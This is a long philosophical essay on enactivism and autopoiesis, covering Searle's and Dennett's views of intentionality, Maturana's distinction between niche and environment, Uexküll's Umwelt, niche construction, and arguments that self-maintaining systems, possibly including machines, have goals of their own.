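# Autopoietic agency, the organism's niche, and intentionality in artificial systems

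## Intentionality, autopoiesis and the enactive view of cognition

Enactivism is a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science that treat cognition as something a living body does as it deals with its surroundings. Most enactivists deny that cognition consists in building and processing an inner picture of the world. The oldest branch grew out of the work of two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the early 1970s described living things as systems that continually produce themselves. They called this kind of organization autopoiesis, from the Greek words for "self" and "making". If cognition is fundamentally the activity by which such a system maintains itself, then a machine that somebody else builds, powers and repairs would seem to lack whatever makes an organism's actions its own. Philosophers dispute whether that follows. The dispute combines the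 philosophical vocabulary of intentionality with the biological vocabulary of organization, closure and coupling, which developed separately.

### Intentionality and where it comes from

A state or activity has intentionality if it is directed at something or about something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, gloss the term as "aboutness", which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg does not. The term is only loosely connected to intentions in the everyday sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry points out, an intention to act is one intentional state among many, including beliefs, hopes, judgments, love and hatred. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, thought that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that nothing physical does.

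Aboutness does not follow the ordinary logic of relations, as Dennett and Haugeland show with two examples. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones also sits next to the Mad Strangler, but a man who hopes that Jones will marry his sister need not hope that the Mad Strangler will. Similarly, nobody can sit next to a person who does not exist, but people can want a two-ton diamond even if none exists. These examples also show why it is hard to say what, in the physical make-up of a brain or a computer, would amount to its being about anything.

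The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats having intentionality and having content as the same thing. A state has content if it represents the world in a way that can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. Many enactivists distinguish intentionality from content. They think a bacterium's activity can aim at something even though nothing in the bacterium is true or false.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle uses thirst to distinguish three kinds of ascription of intentionality. If a person truthfully says she is thirsty, she has a conscious feeling that involves a desire to drink, and she has it however anyone describes her. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means that the speaker is very thirsty, but the same string of letters could have meant something else or nothing at all. Its intentionality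 is derived, because its meaning depends on the people who speak French. When a gardener calls a dry lawn thirsty, the lawn has no intentionality and only behaves as if it had some. Searle insists that this "as-if intentionality" is a figure of speech, not another kind of intentionality. He puts the thermostat that "perceives" a change in temperature in the same class as the lawn.

Others call the intrinsic kind "original". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* credits this way of making the distinction to John Haugeland and illustrates it with a book, whose sentences are about things only because a writer and readers interpret them. By "intrinsic", Searle means only that a state's intentionality is genuine and does not depend on anyone else's use of the state. The word has misled people, but he does not mean that such intentionality is mysterious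 or beyond the reach of science.

Searle argues that anyone who denies the distinction must accept that everything has a mind. A dropped stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following a rule for getting there. If behaving as if it had desires were enough for having them, the stone would have desires. The argument does seem to show that a line is needed somewhere, but it is less helpful in deciding where. Searle concedes that with grasshoppers or fleas "we may not be quite sure what to say". His account of the thirsty person relies on a conscious feeling, and it is no easier to find out whether a flea has conscious feelings than whether it has intentionality. It is harder still to find out for a bacterium or a robot.

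### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) asked when it is useful to explain and predict a thing's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. His example was a person playing chess against a computer. She could take the physical stance and try to work out the computer's next move from its physical state and the laws of nature, which would be possible in principle but hopelessly laborious. She could take the design stance and follow the program step by step, assuming that nothing breaks, but Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to do this. Her best hope is to take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the machine has certain information and the goal of winning, and asking what the most rational move would be.

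People take the intentional stance towards animals every day. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, everybody knows which way it will go, without having studied mice. We suppose that it has noticed the cat and the cheese and that it wants to eat and to avoid danger, and we predict its behaviour from there. Dennett considers it a misplaced worry whether the mouse or the computer *really* has beliefs, because the predictions are the same whatever we call the states we ascribe, and the choice of stance is a practical one.

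Applying the intentional stance requires knowing the system's goal, because nobody can calculate the rational move without it. The chess computer's goal comes from the rules of chess and the people who wanted a machine to play it. Dennett also imagines explorers who find unfamiliar creatures on a distant planet. He writes that they would first have to identify what is dangerous or helpful to the creatures, given their constitution, and then base ascriptions of belief and desire on the creatures' needs for survival and propagation. Even on this very permissive account, then, goals can come from different sources. Enactivists consider this difference fundamental, although Dennett did not.

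Dennett later argued his side with the example of a soft-drink machine. An American machine enters a certain internal state when someone inserts a quarter, and sometimes, by mistake, when someone inserts a worthless slug. If the machine is moved to Panama, the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 trigger exactly the same state. Once its owners there rely on it to collect balboas, accepting an American quarter becomes the mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed. The machine originally counted as a quarter detector because of the shared purpose of the people who designed, owned and used it. Believers in original intentionality can accept all this, since they regard the machine's intentionality as derived. Dennett goes further and denies that human beings are different in principle. In his view, there is no deeper fact about what our own states mean either. *Defending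 Non-Derived Content* (2006), a reply to one of his essays on the subject, disputes that he established this for the contents of thoughts.

Whoever is right about people, nothing happens to Dennett's soft-drink machine if it takes the wrong coin. Its owner bears the loss, a point Dennett does not dwell on. A bacterium, by contrast, may die if it takes in the wrong molecule. A theory of self-production is meant to make this kind of difference precise.

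### Systems that produce themselves

In *Biology of Cognition*, Maturana (1970) objected that biologists spoke of an organism's organization representing its environment, and of sense organs gathering information that the nervous system codes, when nobody had explained what "gathering information" is or what gets coded. He proposed to start by asking what makes an organism a single thing, and answered that its organization is circular. Metabolism releases the energy used to build proteins and other large molecules, and some of those proteins are the enzymes without which metabolism would stop.

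In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela defined an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components meeting two conditions. The components must continually regenerate, through their interactions, the network that produced them, and they must make up the system as a concrete unit in space. The second condition requires the network to produce its own boundary, so a cycle of chemical reactions spread through a pond would not be autopoietic unless it also produced whatever separates it from the pond.

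A bacterium's metabolism and membrane sustain each other. Sugar and other small molecules enter through the membrane. Enzymes break the sugar down, releasing energy that drives the building of larger molecules, including new enzymes and the lipids (fatty molecules) that replace decayed parts of the membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes and half-finished products close together. Without it, they would drift into the surrounding water and meet too rarely to react, and the supply of lipids would run out. A car factory, by contrast, produces cars, and other people have to build and repair the factory itself. Maturana and Varela called systems like this, whose product is something other than themselves, allopoietic.

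The theory distinguishes organization from structure. *Organization* means the relations that must hold among a system's components for it to be the kind of system it is. *Structure* means the actual components and relations that make up a particular system at a given moment. A bacterium that grows, replaces old molecules or starts making a different enzyme changes its structure. Its organization stays the same as long as the loop of self-production continues, and when the loop stops, the bacterium no longer exists. Maturana already drew this distinction in substance in his 1970 essay, where he describes evolution as change in how living systems maintain their circularity, never in the circularity itself.

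The definition does not mention carbon or any other material, because organization consists of relations. Maturana and Varela wrote of "autopoietic machines", with living cells as their main example. Their wording therefore allows for an artificial autopoietic system, but it excludes ordinary artifacts, whose parts come from a factory.

A network is operationally closed when every process in it enables, and is enabled by, some other process in the network. Autopoiesis is the special case in which these processes produce the system's own material components and its boundary. An operationally closed network can still depend on things outside it. A plant needs sunlight, but the sun is not part of the plant's network because nothing the plant does keeps the sun shining. The network can also extend beyond the body. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* entry describes an example,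 discussed by Ezequiel Di Paolo and his co-authors, of insects and spiders that breathe under water by trapping air bubbles in the hairs on their abdomens. The bubble works as an external gill, and so is among the conditions by which the animal sustains itself. Enactivists also look for self-sustaining cycles other than autopoiesis, in the way perception and movement sustain each other and in interactions between people. A machine might achieve this wider kind of closure more easily than chemical self-production, so it matters which of the two a writer treats as the decisive condition.

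Closed networks are still affected by their surroundings. Structural coupling is a history of interactions in which a system and its surroundings trigger changes in each other without either determining what those changes are. Plant roots, for instance, release humic acids that alter the soil, and the altered soil makes it easier for the roots to take up nutrients. How a root responds to changes in the soil depends on the root's own structure, and a different plant in the same soil would respond differently.

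### From living to enaction

Maturana based his account of cognition on the circularity of life. A living system repeatedly returns to the same kind of internal state, and each state requires certain outside conditions before the next can follow. Maturana says this organization implies a prediction that interactions of a kind that occurred before will occur again. The system continues to the next prediction if they do and disintegrates if they do not. He calls a system cognitive if its organization fixes a range of interactions within which it can act in ways relevant to maintaining itself, and he defines cognition as its actual behavior within that range. The classes of interactions open to an organism are its niche, which he distinguishes from the environment an observer sees around it. Every organism is cognitive by this definition, which leads to the claim for which the essay is known,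 that living as a process is a process of cognition, with or without a nervous system.

On this account, organisms without a nervous system already have cognition, and a nervous system widens its range. Organisms that lack one interact only with physical events, as when they absorb a molecule or capture a photon. In a cat, light changes the receptors in the eye, and the cat as a whole then responds to the relations among the activated receptors, which is how a bird can affect it.

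This may be partly a matter of definition rather than discovery. A critic could accept everything Maturana says about cells and still reserve the word "cognition" for creatures that can think about absent things or get something wrong. The essay gives no separate argument against doing so. Maturana says that he will not formally define terms such as "cognition" and "life" but will let their meaning appear through their use, and that each part of the theory is supported by the whole. The claim is therefore hard to test on its own and has to be judged by what it helps to explain.

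Varela took the idea further with the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which introduced the term "enaction". They defined cognition as enaction, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as an organism bringing forth domains of significance through activity that has itself been shaped by its history of interactions with its environment. Their model case was colour, which they argued arises in the way creatures with a certain kind of perception deal with their surroundings. On this view, colours neither exist independently of such creatures nor are private inventions of the mind. They also wanted a science of the mind that took lived experience seriously, and for this they drew on phenomenology and Buddhist practice, neither of which plays any part in Maturana's account of the cell.

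*The Embodied Mind* locates intentionality in action. An organism's actions are always directed at something missing, a situation that is not yet actual, and the situation that results may or may not fulfil the possibilities the organism was acting on. This account is very different from Searle's, which starts from a conscious feeling, and from the idea of a sentence in the head.

Enactivists have since developed different views. *Autopoietic enactivists*, chiefly Thompson, Di Paolo and their co-authors, ground cognition in the self-production and autonomy of living systems. *Sensorimotor enactivists*, led by Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, mainly study perception, which they explain as the exercise of practical knowledge. For example, to feel that a sponge is soft is to know how it will yield if one presses it. *Radical enactivists*, of whom Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin are the best known, deny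 that the most basic forms of cognition involve any knowledge or content.

The label "autopoietic" is contentious because the people it describes now think autopoiesis, as Maturana and Varela first conceived it, is at most necessary for cognition that reaches out into the world, and not sufficient. They have added precariousness, adaptivity and sense-making, and with these the thesis that organisms have purposes of their own. Xabier Barandiaran would prefer the label "autonomist", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Maturana never accepted all of these additions. He and Varela had written in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* that living systems are purposeless, and that purposes belong to an observer's descriptions. Varela later changed his mind about this, but Maturana did not. People can therefore appeal to "autopoietic theory" to support opposite answers to whether a bacterium,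 let alone a machine, has goals.

### The question about machines

Enactivists usually distinguish sharply between organisms and machines. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they hold that organisms set their own norms in the course of staying alive, whereas a machine runs on instructions from outside. That describes a typewriter well, and a computer that executes a fixed program. The implications are less clear for a machine that learns, or for one that could repair and rebuild itself. If such a machine steers towards some states and away from others, its intentionality might be as-if, like the lawn's thirst, or derived, like the meaning of a French sentence, or it might be the machine's own. If self-production makes the difference, it is also unclear how much of it a machine would need, and whether it has to be chemical.

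Philosophers approach these questions through conceptual arguments, for example about whether a system that must maintain itself thereby has something at stake. Theoretical biologists and mathematicians have asked how to define a self-producing organization formally, and whether a computer could have one. Modellers build simple self-maintaining systems in software, and experimenters work with bacteria, chemical compartments and robots. Researchers can now also study trained AI models, which hold conversations and carry out tasks over many steps. Experiments and simulations can establish that a system repairs its boundary or moves away from conditions that would destroy it. Whether the system has aims of its own is a further question, which measurements can settle only for someone who already accepts an argument connecting such behaviour to aims.

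## The niche an organism specifies and the environment an observer describes

Saying what a system is aiming at requires describing the things it deals with, and that description may depend more on the observer than on the system. A biologist who reports that a bacterium is swimming towards food has divided the contents of the water into food and everything else, a division she could have made before any bacterium was there. Maturana thought that biologists often mistook such descriptions for facts about the organism, and in 1970 he tried to prevent this by distinguishing an organism's niche from the environment in which an observer finds it.

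### Two overlapping sets

Maturana starts with the observer, because "anything said is said by an observer". An observer is a human being, and so a living system herself, but she can interact with an organism and its surroundings separately. She can examine a bacterium under a microscope, measure the sugar in the water at another time, and then relate the two by noting that the bacterium moves towards higher concentrations. The bacterium cannot compare itself with the water from outside. An observer therefore always has some interactions that the organism lacks.

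Every entity has a domain of interactions, the set of all interactions it can enter into. Heat can expand a stone and a kick can move it, while photographic film reacts to light but not to sound. If the entity is simple enough, researchers can compute the whole domain, as Randall Beer did for the glider, a small moving pattern in the computer-generated world called the Game of Life. Maturana calls a domain cognitive only if the system has a circular organization, because only then do its interactions affect whether that organization continues. A bacterium that takes up sugar, for example, fuels the processes by which it takes up sugar, whereas film darkens in light whether or not darkening helps the film persist. On this account, a selective response is not by itself evidence of cognition.

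A living system's niche is its domain of interactions. The niche looks like part of the environment to an observer, because she sees the organism among many things and notices that it responds to a few of them. For the organism, the niche is everything, because it has no means of interacting with the rest.

An organism's niche is the set of classes of interactions open to it. Its environment is the set of those open to the observer that she treats as the organism's surroundings. Maturana holds that the two overlap only to the extent that organism and observer have comparable organizations, and he counts the observer's instruments as part of her. If the organism is a honeybee and the observer a botanist, the yellow of a petal is in both the niche and the environment, because the bee and the botanist both respond to it. Deep red light is in the environment but not the niche, since bees do not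 see it. The ultraviolet markings on many petals were in the niche but not the environment until people had instruments to detect them.

Maturana claims that each set always has a remainder that the other lacks. This is plausible enough for E, but it is hard to support with an example for N, because an observer can interact with anything she can point to, at least through her instruments. The ultraviolet markings work as an example only in retrospect. Maturana instead argues that a system's organization determines what it can interact with, and that the observer's organization differs from the bee's, so a complete overlap would be surprising. This is a reason to expect a remainder, but not a proof that one would survive every improvement in instruments.

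A niche may also group together events that an observer of the environment can tell apart, because an organism's organization specifies classes of interactions, not particular ones. If f_s(x) is the change that an event x triggers in an organism in state s, then x and y are the same for the organism in that state whenever f_s(x) = f_s(y). Maturana makes this point about the nervous system, for which two interactions are identical if they produce the same pattern of relative activity among nerve cells, however different they look to an observer. The classes can also change during an organism's life, because each interaction may alter its structure and therefore what can affect it next.

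Maturana includes in the niche, N, only the interactions an organism can go through without losing its identity. In *Biology of Language*, Maturana (1978) assigns interactions that destroy the organism to a separate "domain of disintegration". Boiling water is therefore outside the niche of an ordinary bacterium, even though it makes a great difference to the bacterium. This definition does not distinguish good interactions from bad ones, so anyone who wants organisms to have something at stake will need a further idea.

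An organism can also take part in events as something other than an organism. Maturana (1978), in *Cognition*, contrasts two animals courting with the same two animals colliding by accident. An observer can watch either event, but only the courtship involves the animals' self-production and counts as a biological phenomenon.

*Cognition* also changes the vocabulary. It calls the domain in which a thing operates as a whole its "medium", and uses "environment" for the domain in which an observer sees it as a separate thing. The medium has the role that the niche had in 1970, but it may also include features that appear to the observer to lie inside the organism, since the organism's organization determines the medium. Maturana imagines an observer small enough to stand in the gap between two nerve cells. This observer would treat the rest of the organism as surroundings, and would see a nervous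 system with an input on one side of the gap and an output on the other, where a full-sized observer sees continuous nervous tissue. The example helps explain part of the claim about remainders, because it shows that an observer may have everything relevant in view and still draw the boundary in the wrong place.

### What becomes of information and representation

*The Tree of Knowledge* (1987), which Maturana and Varela wrote for general readers, contains their best-known illustration. A man has spent his whole life inside a submarine and has learned to operate it. People on the shore watch it surface and congratulate him over the radio on avoiding the reefs. He doesn't understand them, because he knows nothing of reefs or even of a submarine. He only pushed levers and turned knobs to maintain certain relations between the readings on his dials. Maturana's 1970 version of the story was about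 a pilot who lands in total darkness, and in the 1978 version the pilot tells his admirers that he did not fly at all.

The navigator stands for the nervous system, which has only its own states to work with. People on the shore see a vessel avoiding rocks because they have access to both the vessel and the rocks. The example shows that a system can behave successfully in its surroundings without describing them in an onlooker's terms, but not that the dials carry no information about the reefs. If the depth reading had nothing to do with the depth of the water, the navigator would have run aground. Another weakness of the analogy is that the navigator reads his dials and knows what he wants them to show, while there is presumably nobody inside a nervous system to do that.

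There are separate arguments against the idea that genes and nervous systems contain information about the environment. Maturana asks us to imagine two groups of thirteen workers, each building a house. The first group has a leader with a book of plans and drawings of the finished building. The second group has no leader, and each worker has a copy of the same book, which only explains what to do in a given position relative to the others. It does not contain the words "house", "pipe" or "window". Because the workers start from different places, they follow different instructions, and the result is a house, though only an onlooker needs to know that. Maturana argues that genomes resemble the second group's book because they specify a process without describing what it will produce.

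This is a good argument against treating the genome as a blueprint. Maturana reaches the more general conclusion that information exists only for observers by defining information as an observer's degree of uncertainty among alternatives she has specified herself. But a biologist who chooses whether to distinguish ten concentrations of sugar or a hundred still has to measure how closely the state of a bacterium's receptors depends on the concentration, because her choice alone does not determine the result.

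In *Biology of Language*, Maturana argues from scientific method that no interaction is "instructive", meaning that the state a system ends up in never depends wholly on the thing acting on it. If systems had instructive interactions, they would all end up in the same state whenever the same thing acted on them, and nobody could tell them apart. But scientists do tell systems apart, by their different reactions to what seems to be the same cause. Maturana concludes that to speak of transferring information is at best a metaphor.

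The argument does rule out systems that contribute nothing to their own reactions, but probably few people who talk about signals believe in such systems. A radio broadcast has no effect on a brick, but it conveys a weather forecast to someone with a receiver tuned to the right frequency. The receiver's structure matters a great deal, but the loudspeaker's output still depends on what the station sends.

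Varela found a use for the vocabulary of codes. In a 1979 passage quoted in Enola Gaia's *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, he allows that something is a symbol if it abbreviates a lawful chain of events within a system's own closure. Three bases in a row "encode" an amino acid in the sense that they regularly occur with a certain step in how the cell makes proteins. The whole pattern lies inside the cell, so this kind of code need not refer to anything outside it.

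In 1970, Maturana still said that states of the nervous system represent relations arising at the sensory surfaces, though not an independent world beyond them, and he added that it is the observer who sees this correspondence. By 1978, in *Cognition*, he denied that organisms or their nervous systems operate on representations at all. An observer can match changes in an organism to features of its medium, but representations exist only in the observer's description of this match.

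The 1970 essay draws some experimental support from a 1963 study by Richard Held and Alan Hein. They reported that a kitten kept in darkness, except when it was passively carried around by another cat's movements, did not learn to guide its behaviour by sight. For Maturana, this means that what looks like the visual handling of an environment is really the building up of correlations between muscles and senses. The experiment counts against the idea that an animal learns to see just by receiving enough images. It does not settle whether a kitten that walks about by itself forms representations while it learns, because forming them might require feedback from its own movements.

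Maturana's view leaves very little room for saying that an organism has made a mistake. If a dog takes a slipper to play with, an observer may say that the dog does not know what slippers are for. If a teacher asks a student to find the height of a tower with an altimeter, and the student uses the length of the instrument to triangulate, the teacher may fail him in physics. Maturana considers both performances flawless. The dog has dealt properly with a toy and the student with a problem in geometry, and the mistakes exist only relative to what the observer and the teacher expected. Dennett says something similar about the soft-drink machine, whose errors depend on its owners' purposes, but Maturana applies the idea to a living animal. He also holds that an organism is either structurally coupled to its medium or disintegrating. But a frog that snaps at a pebble and lives seems to have made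 a mistake, and not just by a zoologist's standards, which is something Maturana's terms give us no way to say.

### Uexküll's tick and Varela's bacterium

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll had described something very like the niche several decades earlier. His example in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934) is a female tick that waits on a twig for a mammal to pass. She is blind and deaf. The smell of butyric acid, which mammals' skin glands give off, makes her let go. If she lands on something warm, she searches by touch for a hairless patch and bores in. She will then suck up any liquid at the right temperature, whether or not it is blood. A passing deer also has a colour, a voice and many other properties that do not affect her. Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the animal's world, which is made up of such cues and responses. He called what a human being sees around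 the animal its *Umgebung*, or surroundings, and remarked that these are nothing but our own human Umwelt.

In terms of the two sets, the deer's colour belongs to E but not to N, and warm blood and warm water fall into one class for the tick and two for the biologist. Uexküll's Umwelt closely resembles Maturana's niche, but an Umwelt always belongs to a subject. It consists of what an animal perceives and what it acts on, and Uexküll thought of animals as subjects in a full sense, not as mechanisms. A niche requires no perceiver, so when a plant captures a photon and carries out a step of photosynthesis, the interaction belongs to the plant's niche even though Maturana does not suppose that the plant perceives anything.

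Varela came closer to Uexküll as he moved away from Maturana. In "Organism: A Meshwork of Selfless Selves" (1991), he distinguishes an organism's environment, which is its physical and chemical surroundings, from its world, which is the environment as it exists for the organism, from the perspective its self-maintenance provides. This world contains what Varela calls a surplus of significance. For example, a sugar molecule becomes food only when a bacterium swims up the sugar gradient and uses it to keep itself going.

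"Environment" here means the physical surroundings themselves, whereas in 1970 it meant what an observer can interact with. Maturana could object that a physicist's or chemist's description of those surroundings is still an observer's description. More importantly, the world includes an evaluation that the niche lacks. Water hot enough to kill a bacterium outright is outside its niche, but water that is growing too warm, and that the bacterium can still escape, is inside the niche and *bad* for it in Varela's sense. If Varela is right, the evaluation is the bacterium's own, whereas for Maturana it would be something else that an observer adds.

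### Organisms that remake their surroundings

In biology, *niche construction* is the process by which organisms modify their own and each other's local environments. A tick barely changes the forest, while a colony of beavers may flood part of it. In *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, Thompson (2025) lists nests, dams, trails, shade and changes to the chemistry of land, sea and air as examples. He welcomes younger enactivists' use of the idea because it gives biological substance to the old claim that enaction "brings forth a world".

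Alva Noë, the sensorimotor enactivist, had long resisted that claim, holding that we make experience and not the world. In 2021 he conceded that his position was not so different from Thompson and Varela's, since to act in a situation is to alter it. Thompson thinks Noë's own theory of perception supports something stronger. When the eyes move along a straight line, the stimulation they receive does not change, but a curved line produces a different pattern. What counts as straight for a perceiver thus depends on how stimulation changes with movement. Thompson also cites work by Mark Wexler, who found that people judge depth and shape differently when their own movement changes the view than when they undergo the same movement passively.

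Wexler's results are good evidence that perception depends on action, but they do not show that action makes the objects we perceive. As Thompson notes, a phrase like "the perceptual world" can mean the way the world appears to us, or the world itself, which we bring to presence. Noë's older position, that our bodies determine how an independent world appears to us, fits the experiments just as well.

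Thompson reports three versions of the argument that organisms make their environments in a more literal sense, through niche construction. Konrad Werner (2020) draws on work by Barry Smith and Achille Varzi and defines a niche by its parts, boundary and location. He argues that all three depend on what organisms do, so a niche cannot exist before its occupant. Giovanni Rolla and Nara Figueiredo (2023) conclude in "Bringing forth a world, literally" that organism and environment constitute the world together. Di Paolo (2023) contrasts this idea with the Umwelt, which he takes to be an independent environment as a particular organism interprets it. He holds that organisms produce a world through the material consequences of activity that is meaningful to them.

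Di Paolo distinguishes two readings of "bringing forth a world", and Thompson adopts both. On the *ontological* reading, a world is the open field of possibilities within which anything can show up for someone as present or absent, and this field would not exist without enaction. The *ontic* reading is about particular bodies, habits and niches that shape one another. Beavers and dams illustrate the ontic reading but are not obviously relevant to the ontological one.

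Werner's claim that a niche depends on its occupant for what it *is*, and not only for how it came about, also needs qualifying. A dam can outlast the beavers that built it, and the pile of wood then still exists although it is no longer any beaver's niche. So it is reasonable to say that being a niche depends constitutively on an organism, while the wood and water that make up the niche depend on the organism only causally, if at all.

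By this point "niche" has three meanings, which a beaver can illustrate.

| Sense | What belongs to it | In the beaver's case |
|---|---|---|
| Domain of interactions (Maturana) | Every class of interaction the organism can enter into and survive | Whatever can affect a beaver, or be affected by it, without killing it |
| World of significance (Varela) | What matters to the organism's continued existence, as it matters from the organism's side | Deep water as a refuge, a leak as a threat |
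| Altered habitat (niche construction) | Surroundings that organisms have physically changed | The dam, the pond and the flooded trees |

Reshaping a habitat and having a world of significance do not always occur together. A beaver's pond also changes life for trout and willows, so the habitat altered by one species enters the domains of interactions of many. The tick has an Umwelt but builds next to nothing. A river cuts its own valley and then flows where the valley leads, but nobody supposes that anything matters to the river. Evidence that a system reshapes its surroundings, which in turn shape its behaviour, is therefore not evidence that it has a world of significance. Di Paolo's account requires that the activity be meaningful. This excludes the river, but because the account already assumes meaning, the reshaping cannot be used to prove it.

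### Is the niche just another description?

Maturana defines the niche without mentioning an observer, although he writes the definition as one. He concedes that the relation between an organism's behaviour and its niche "lies exclusively in the cognitive domain of the observer". If so, a biologist who lists the things a tick responds to is only describing another part of her own environment, and it is unclear how the tick's niche still contrasts with that environment. If she insists that the niche is more than she describes, she seems to be talking about something she has just said she cannot describe. The editors who introduced Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) noticed this difficulty, and wrote of an "almost paradoxical posture" in which one describes living systems by what lies outside the domain of descriptions.

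The objection gets worse if we apply the theory to the biologist. She too is a living system with a closed domain of interactions. Ticks, trees and cells are then items in her domain, and it is hard to see how cells could explain why she has one. Thompson brings a very similar charge against predictive processing, the theory that the brain continually predicts its sensory input. Some of its supporters say that we directly experience only the content of the brain's model. Thompson replies that the brain would then be available to us only as more of that content, so the model's physical basis would become part of the model. One could make the same objection to the submarine story. Readers find it convincing because they imagine seeing the reefs from the shore, a view nobody has ever had if every observer lives in a submarine.

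In *Cognition*, Maturana accepts the circularity of his project, writing that we have to use cognition to analyse cognition and that the alternative is to leave it unexplained. *Biology of Language* extends the point to science. Scientific statements hold for a "standard observer" who can carry out the required operations, and Maturana thinks the power of science rests on this dependence, which allows us to deal with the domain we live in. A theory of knowers can apply to its own author without being viciously circular, and one that exempted its author would be worse. But in the 1970 essay, Maturana says that he has proved his analysis valid by deriving the observer from the biology of living systems. This is too strong, because a false theory could also account consistently for its own author.

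A better reply to the first objection is that describing a niche is different from determining what is in it. In *Cognition*, Maturana says that the organism, not the observer, defines the medium. A biologist chooses which substances to test on a tick and names them, but the tick's reactions determine which ones make a difference to it. If she found that ticks also respond to carbon dioxide, she would have to correct her list. She could also discover that two things she had always distinguished have exactly the same effect on the tick. Someone who studies a machine can use this method too, and should not assume that the machine sorts its inputs as its builders label them.

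This reply treats the tick's reactions as facts that hold whatever anyone says about them, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Maturana's 1970 essay. There he calls reality, understood as a universe of independent entities, a fiction of the domain of descriptions. The distinction between niche and environment does not require that view. One can accept that organisms differ in what they can interact with, and that observers tend to project their own categories, and still believe that ticks and deer exist independently of the biologists who observe them.

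Maturana denied that he was an idealist. He says that we need to assume some substratum in which interactions take place but cannot describe it apart from an observer, and he quotes Wittgenstein's advice to be silent about what we cannot speak of. In *Distinguishing the Observer*, Ernst von Glasersfeld, a constructivist who wrote sympathetically about Maturana, concedes that the sceptics' arguments are enough to demolish the belief in knowledge of an objective world, without help from biology or autopoiesis. He says the remaining task is to explain how our knowledge relates to the medium we live in without assuming a match between them that nobody could demonstrate. If von Glasersfeld is right, the biology of cognition offers an account of how knowledge can work to people who have already given up realism, but it is not evidence against realism.

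Thompson answers the charge of idealism by separating the world from nature. By "world" he means the lived setting in which things show up with a foreground and a background, a structure that physics does not describe. He says that nature contains our world, while the intelligibility of nature lies within our world. An idealist would deny the first claim. The second is compatible with a good deal of realism, since it concerns how nature becomes intelligible, not whether it exists. Thompson also rejects the picture of a mind enclosed with its own contents, and so rejects the most natural reading of the submarine story.

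Enactivists can also answer by appealing to niche construction. Thompson counts Thomas van Es, who discusses realism and idealism in "Off the beaten path" (2024), among those who use niche construction to explain how organisms bring forth worlds. If bringing forth a world includes building dams, it cannot happen only in the mind, because a beaver's dam raises the water for trout too. This answer avoids idealism about the altered habitat, but it concedes that something was there beforehand, since beavers build with trees that grew without their help.

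## Philosophical arguments that self-maintenance gives a system its own goals

Enactivists who side with Varela against Maturana hold that sugar is good for a bacterium whether or not an observer says so. Their argument, which several authors developed over some decades, runs roughly as follows:

1. A living system continually produces the processes and materials it consists of, including its own boundary.
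2. The system is precarious, because each of these processes would run down if the others stopped sustaining it.
3. The system therefore lasts only while certain things happen, and its own organization determines what they are.
4. Whatever has to happen for the system to last is a norm for that system, which it can meet or fail to meet.
5. Some systems detect that they are drifting towards failure and change their dealings with their surroundings so as to avoid it.
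6. A system that regulates its dealings with its surroundings by its own norms is an agent, and meeting those norms is its goal.

The first two premises are biological claims, and the third more or less follows from them. Most of the dispute is about the fourth, which moves from what must happen for a system to last to what *ought* to happen from the system's point of view. A river, for example, lasts only if rain falls, but nobody thinks a drought violates one of the river's norms.

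### Metabolism and the torpedo

The central idea comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who contrasted how organisms and stones persist in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone persists by keeping the same matter, without having to do anything, while an organism constantly replaces its matter and would die if it stopped, so it exists only by continuing to do something. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency* (2009) quotes a later essay in which Jonas says of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

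Jonas used the contrast to criticize cybernetics, the science of control and feedback. In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had proposed calling behaviour purposeful if feedback from a goal steers it, and one of their examples was a target-seeking torpedo. Jonas replied that the torpedo serves a purpose without having one of its own. Feedback connects sensing to steering, but an animal also has needs, so it matters to the animal whether the two work together. A fox chases a hare because it has to eat, whereas a torpedo has no need that hitting its target would meet, and the impact destroys it.

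Jonas's example combines two differences between foxes and torpedoes: people gave the torpedo its purpose, and the torpedo has no needs. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charging station when its battery runs low has something like a need, although people designed it that way. Enactivists answer by appealing to precariousness. If the vacuum cleaner's battery goes flat, its motors and circuits stay intact, and somebody can recharge it next year. A bacterium that runs out of energy begins to lose the parts it would use to take up more. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) quotes a 2014 passage in which Di Paolo and Thompson describe such a system as "inherently restless", since it has to keep delaying the breakdown its own parts tend toward.

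Randall Beer and Di Paolo examined the idea in *The theoretical foundations of enaction: Precariousness* (2023), using the glider from the Game of Life as a toy case. They distinguish three kinds of fragility. A system as a whole may fall apart, its processes may stop when the rest of the network no longer supports them, and it may need a supply of energy to stay away from thermodynamic equilibrium. A sandcastle is fragile as a whole, but its grains do not need each other to keep existing. It therefore does not satisfy the argument's second premise, which is about processes.

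Precariousness varies even among organisms. Some bacteria form spores that survive for years with almost no metabolism, and in this respect a spore resembles the vacuum cleaner with a flat battery more than the fox. An enactivist could say that a spore has no goals until it germinates. That is consistent, but it implies that an organism can lose its goals for years and then regain them.

### Natural purposes

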